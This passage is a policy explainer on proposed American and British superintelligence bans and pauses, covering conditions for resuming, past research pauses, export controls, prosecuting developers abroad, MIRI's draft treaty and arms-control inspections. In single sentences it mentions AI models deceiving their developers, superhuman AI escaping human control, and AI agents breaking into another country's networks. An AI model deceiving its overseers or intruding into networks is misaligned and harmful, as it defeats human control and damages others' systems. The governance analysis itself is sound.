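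Competition makes it hard for a company to stop for long. In February, Anthropic changed its safety policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Before the US bill, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had both said they would support slowing down or pausing if others did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. A legal pause would partly meet that condition by stopping every American developer on the same day, but developers abroad could continue.

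### Other conditions for resuming

The simplest condition for resuming development is a date. A fixed period is easy to enforce, but it ends whether or not anyone has used the time well. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, but the laboratories ignored the request.

Under Sanders's data-centre bill, Congress would decide when construction could resume. It would first have to pass legislation with federal safety reviews, protections for workers and the environment, and a say for local communities, according to a summary of the bill. Today a developer that dislikes regulation benefits when Congress does nothing, but under the bill it would have to persuade Congress to regulate before it could build. But Congress has passed very little AI legislation, so the moratorium could last for many years. A later Congress could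 also repeal it without passing any safeguards.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the permanent ban but supports an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he is also open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, until there are much better ideas about regulation and alignment (making AI do what people intend). Unlike the sponsors' condition, his depends on progress in AI safety itself. But someone would have to judge when the ideas were good enough, and experts disagree even about whether today's models have crossed a company's own safety thresholds.

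The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets the most demanding condition. Its signatories want superintelligence banned until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes this condition as one of the reasons for Sanders's data-centre bill.

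The Statement concerns only superintelligence, so its condition of scientific consensus and public support would be far too strict for ending the general pause. Many models above 10^25 operations are already in use, and no scientific consensus preceded them. The condition makes more sense for superintelligence, but scientific consensus is hard to measure. Congress could commission a survey of researchers and require, say, 80% to agree. It would have to decide who counts as a researcher and whether employees who would profit from the project may take part. Public support is easier to measure with polls, though the results would depend heavily on the wording and could change quickly after a cure for a disease or a serious accident.

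Even if the US bill required scientific consensus before anyone could lift the ban, a later Congress could repeal that requirement along with the ban. The main protection would be the difficulty of repeal, which would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

The department might also weaken the ban without repealing it. It would presumably design the tests for whether a system exceeds human performance "across most domains". If it counted a thousand domains, including plumbing and childcare, a system that outdid every scientist might not count as a superintelligence. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A judge could therefore reject such a test, but only if someone challenged it, and the company that benefited from the test would not do so.

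### How three earlier pauses ended

| Pause | Period | Length | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US funding for some gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017 | 38 months | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
| US flights of the Boeing 737 MAX | March 2019 to November 2020 | 20 months | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Certain recombinant-DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months | Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California |

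Gain-of-function research changes an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. After several accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House paused funding for such research if it might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. This pause is the closest precedent for the US bill because the government ended it when it had a new review process, not when scientists agreed the experiments were safe. It stopped 21 projects at first, and NIH let ten resume before the pause ended.

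The government took more than three years to write a policy for a small field whose work it funded and whose researchers it already knew. A new department would have to hire staff and write rules for a much larger industry, so the two years assumed for the planned training run may be optimistic.

The review that followed was also secretive. In 2019 the magazine *Science* reported that a government panel had approved two bird flu projects without announcing it. In May 2025, Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. They missed the deadline, so putting a date in the US bill would not guarantee that officials meet it.

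The 737 MAX shows the advantage of an established regulator. The FAA grounded the plane after its second crash, and Boeing spent months predicting an early return. In December 2019 the head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, told the company to stop pushing for an unrealistic schedule. Boeing dismissed its chief executive later that month. Dickson flew the plane himself before he signed the order to end the grounding.

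The FAA also separated clearing the design from approving individual planes. It had previously let Boeing do much of the certification work, but this time it kept the power to inspect and approve each newly built 737 MAX. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions. Europe's cleared the plane in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

The AI department's job looks harder than the FAA's was. Investigators had found software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down, so the FAA knew what Boeing had to fix and could test the repair. Nobody has a similar diagnosis for an AI model that deceives its developer. The FAA also had decades of experience and thousands of staff when the grounding began.

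The recombinant-DNA pause was voluntary. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that didn't already have them. Almost all scientists seem to have complied. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety measures matched to the risk, while the most dangerous experiments should wait. In June 1976 the NIH turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded.

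Like the AI companies in 2026, the scientists at Asilomar were deciding whether to resume their own work. They had less money at stake than AI developers do, and they could agree on common rules because they had all stopped at the same time. Even so, some people did not trust them to speak for the public.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of local residents to study them. The residents questioned scientists on both sides for months, and early in 1977 they recommended that the work go ahead with stricter safeguards than NIH required. The council agreed. A similar panel could question the department's scientists before the department ended the AI pause. Its members would not be seeking a charter or trying to please the president.

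## How would a ban reach developers in other countries?

A company in Beijing could keep training its models throughout an American pause. It wouldn't need a charter from the department, and its executives would have little reason to fear imprisonment in the US. The most serious objection to the US bill is that a ban in one country could move development abroad and give rivals the lead.

### The race with China

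President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". According to Roll Call, he said the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, and he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He therefore rejects both a ban at home and the kind of agreement that would extend it abroad. In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not.

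Casar told reporters that people in the tech industry and elsewhere oppose a compulsory American pause unless other countries agree to one too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports a slowdown on the same condition.

Even people who want a worldwide halt accept much of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the pause lasted two years, as assumed earlier, Chinese developers could be ahead for the last 18 months. They might advance more slowly without new American models to learn from, so catching up may take longer than six months, but a few extra months would still leave them time to take the lead.

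Sanders and Casar say they want a halt in the United States and an agreement with other countries. In a release reprinted by Orlando Advocate, Casar said the bill pushes for agreements "so that no one, anywhere, builds AI too powerful for humans to control". Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits, including a ban on superintelligence, with China's president, Xi Jinping.

Trump's argument also assumes that the winner of the race would control what it had built. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement argues that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe, whichever country builds it. If that is right, the United States gains nothing by building it first.

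This reply supports the permanent ban much better than the pause. A Chinese lead in models that write software or find security flaws would be a real economic and military advantage, even if nobody built a superintelligence. The pause would certainly give up some of that advantage, in return for a reduction in risk that depends partly on what China does.

If the United States stops developing advanced AI before it negotiates with China, it will have less to offer in exchange for China stopping, but if it is still racing ahead, it will struggle to convince China that the technology is too dangerous to build. Congress could address both problems by passing the pause with a review after, say, a year, so that China would know the American halt might end if it didn't join.

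### Export controls

The United States can slow foreign developers down without waiting for an international agreement. Its most powerful tool is its control over chips, because American companies design most of the best ones. The US government also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or designs.

As its sponsors describe it, the US bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures "such as export controls", but it wouldn't itself forbid any exports. The department would have to work with the State Department on the agreements. The sponsors don't say which chips the controls should cover, or which buyers.

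The data-centre moratorium that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March is far more specific. It would require the commerce secretary to block sales of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for large-scale AI work to any country without laws comparable to those the bill would establish in the U.S. The block would also cover resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

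A rule like this would give other governments a reason to copy American law. But the March bill would require them to copy many provisions, even those protecting consumers from higher electricity bills and requiring union jobs at data centres. Read strictly, it would probably cut off Britain and Japan along with China. A version written for the superintelligence ban could require only a comparable ban and pause, which a friendly government might adopt.

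Smugglers also evade export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had probably brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000, enough for 14 clusters like the 10,000-chip one in the earlier example. China also makes its own chips, though fewer and weaker ones, and a complete American embargo would give it a stronger reason to make more.

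The controls also depend on the president. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Some members of both parties want Congress to have more say. A bipartisan Senate bill on chip exports went to the Banking Committee on 30 April, according to LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

### Americans who move abroad

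If the chief executive of an American developer responds to the pause by training its next model at a new laboratory in London, whether she has committed an American crime depends on how Congress writes the law. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Neither the sponsors' release nor the press accounts of the bill mention conduct abroad.

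Congress can punish citizens for what they do in other countries. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines against an oil executive who had moved to France and ignored orders to come home and testify in a corruption trial. Americans already need the government's permission to help produce nuclear material abroad, a requirement that is a close model for an AI ban.

This kind of threat can quickly change the behaviour of people who want to keep their ties to their home country. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping certain advanced chip factories in China. Within days, ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines those factories need, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

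The threat of prosecution works less well on people who don't plan to return to the United States. Countries normally extradite someone only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, so Britain would probably refuse to send back an executive for work that is legal in London. China has no extradition treaty with the United States. A third country could arrest a foreign executive, but it can face retaliation for doing so. Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request in December 2018. China jailed two Canadians days later and released them only when she went home in 2021.

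### Money and customers

Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from many kinds of investment in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the US bill. Congress could extend the rule to every country without a comparable ban. This would hurt a start-up that moved to Dubai to escape the pause but still wanted investment from California, though it would have little effect on a laboratory backed by the Chinese state.

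A government also has some power over foreign companies because it controls their access to its market. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever the provider is based. The United States could similarly bar any company that trains forbidden systems elsewhere from selling anything to Americans. This would put pressure on companies with a large American business, but not on military laboratories, which have no customers to lose.

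These measures would therefore stop most American companies from relocating. They might delay Chinese developers, perhaps by more than the six months that the draft agreement allows for, but they couldn't stop a determined government.

### Britain's position

The British bill aims to promote progress towards an international consensus on prohibiting the most powerful AI systems, according to Mondaq (2026). Its definition of superintelligence depends on the damage a system could do to British security, so a system in Nevada could meet it, but British police couldn't enforce a ban there.

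Britain designs some important chip technology but has far less control than the United States over the supply of AI chips. A British ban would directly affect one of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. DeepMind's researchers could move to Google's offices in California unless the United States also had a ban. Together, the two bills would remove that option and make extradition between the countries much easier.

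Mondaq reports that Britain's Cabinet Office rejected the kill-switch amendment, a milder measure than a ban, partly because blocking access in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This is true, but a shutdown power could still protect a British hospital from a system running in a British data centre.

Few other governments seem ready to follow Sanders and Sobel. Forkast (2026) contrasts their approach with that of the G20, a group of large economies that favours handling AI through existing regulators.

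### MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest plan for a worldwide ban is the draft agreement that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and bring in as many other countries as possible. The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which the team thinks could take decades.

The draft sets two limits on training compute, both much lower than the American limit. The last column uses the 10,000 chips from the earlier example.

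| Operations in a training run | Draft agreement | US pause | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Free | Free | Under 42 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | Free | 42 minutes to 3 days |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | Prohibited | Free | 3 to 29 days |
| 10^25 or more | Prohibited | Prohibited | 29 days or more |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4×10^24 operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5×10^24. The US pause would allow a developer to train either model, provided it had no precursor characteristics, but the draft agreement would prohibit both. To join such an agreement, the United States would have to cut its own threshold to a tenth. The researchers chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms keep improving. The draft would allow people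 to keep using existing models.

The coalition would also gather the world's AI chips in facilities it could monitor. Nobody could keep more computing power outside these facilities than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take almost five years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 operations, so the rule would make that limit hard to exceed secretly. But they could reach 10^22 operations, enough to require approval, in 18 days. A small laboratory could therefore carry out such a run unnoticed without approval, and the coalition would have to rely on the laboratory's honesty or lower the chip limit.

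Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using much the same methods as a domestic regulator. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would then develop tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips so that fewer inspections were needed. The draft would also forbid some research, including algorithmic work that brings superintelligence closer. Interviews and whistleblowers would be used to detect it.

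An earlier version of the MIRI team's proposal relied on a highly centralised international authority to verify compliance. The notes to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, cite a nuclear precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was created by a separate treaty. The newer draft leaves most of the verification to the United States and China, which would use their own intelligence services, with an international technical body to coordinate. This is more realistic, because neither government would rely on somebody else's inspectors for its security, but smaller countries would have to trust the two superpowers to judge each other and everyone else.

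A country that broke the agreement would face sanctions, visa bans and the loss of chip supplies. If those failed, the coalition would "disrupt" the project, which could mean anything from a cyberattack on a data centre to an air strike. The coalition could also act against a country that had never joined, since a superintelligence built there would be just as dangerous. It is hard to see how the coalition would use force against China or the United States, the two countries most able to break the rules. The main deterrent for each would be the threat that the other would start training again.

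An executive council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would have the power to relax the limits. The researchers kept the council small so that it could change the agreement quickly. If each member had a veto, either could keep the halt in place, but the two together could end it for the whole world. Other countries would have given up their own AI projects and would have no vote unless the council admitted them.

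The researchers acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and America's lead, could expose secrets to foreign inspectors, and might open some routes to authoritarian control, although they think the present course is worse in that last respect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, still conceded that the political will did not exist. The team therefore also describes a series of smaller steps towards the full agreement, although the notes to the earlier treaty draft had advised governments against starting small.

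### Inspections under two arms treaties

The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons give some idea of how such an agreement might work in practice.

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1997 |
| Routine inspections | IAEA checks nuclear material that states without nuclear weapons have declared | An international organisation in The Hague checks declared sites |
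| Suspicious sites | IAEA can ask for a special inspection, but has no way to force entry | Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse |
| Response to a breach | IAEA's board reports it to the UN Security Council | Members can suspend the state's rights and refer the case to the UN |
| Notice to leave | Three months | 90 days |

North Korea shows how the nuclear treaty can fail. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found from samples that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The next year it refused to let them into two suspected waste sites. After a decade of deals and disputes, it left the treaty in January 2003, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The inspectors had done their job, but the other members couldn't agree on a punishment that would make North Korea stop, and years of sanctions since then haven't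 stopped it.

The chemical treaty has a better record. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which completed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes that member states had declared. That total excludes any weapons that members hid. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. The other members suspended its voting rights in 2021, a light penalty for using nerve gas. Russia, Syria's ally, had repeatedly used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria. China and the United States also have vetoes, so an AI agreement that relied on the Security Council couldn't punish either of them.

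No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection. If one did, the host country could take up to 108 hours to let inspectors into the site. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could use that time to delete its logs and send the model weights elsewhere. It couldn't easily move 10,000 chips past inspectors waiting at the gate, which is a good reason to base an AI agreement on chips.

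The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to make the acts it bans a crime, and to apply that law to its own citizens wherever they are. If an AI agreement copied this rule, developing banned AI would be illegal in every member country, and extradition between members would be much simpler.

Military attacks can undermine inspections. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could also cause inspectors to lose access and track of what they were monitoring, and any model weights that survived would be much easier to hide than uranium.

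### What have the United States and China agreed?

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Before the outcome was known, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had earlier asked for an "enforceable" and "verifiable" deal.

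The two presidents agreed to less than that. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). China's statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

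Neither of these would enforce a ban. The dialogue only commits the two sides to talk. The incident channel lets one government warn the other when something has gone wrong, for instance if agents from an American laboratory break into a Chinese network. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit what anyone may train.

Talks like these can lead to further agreements. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaties limiting nuclear weapons systems in 1972. American inspectors entered Soviet missile bases only after a 1987 treaty. MIRI's draft would require China and the United States to allow on-site inspections of their chips from the start.
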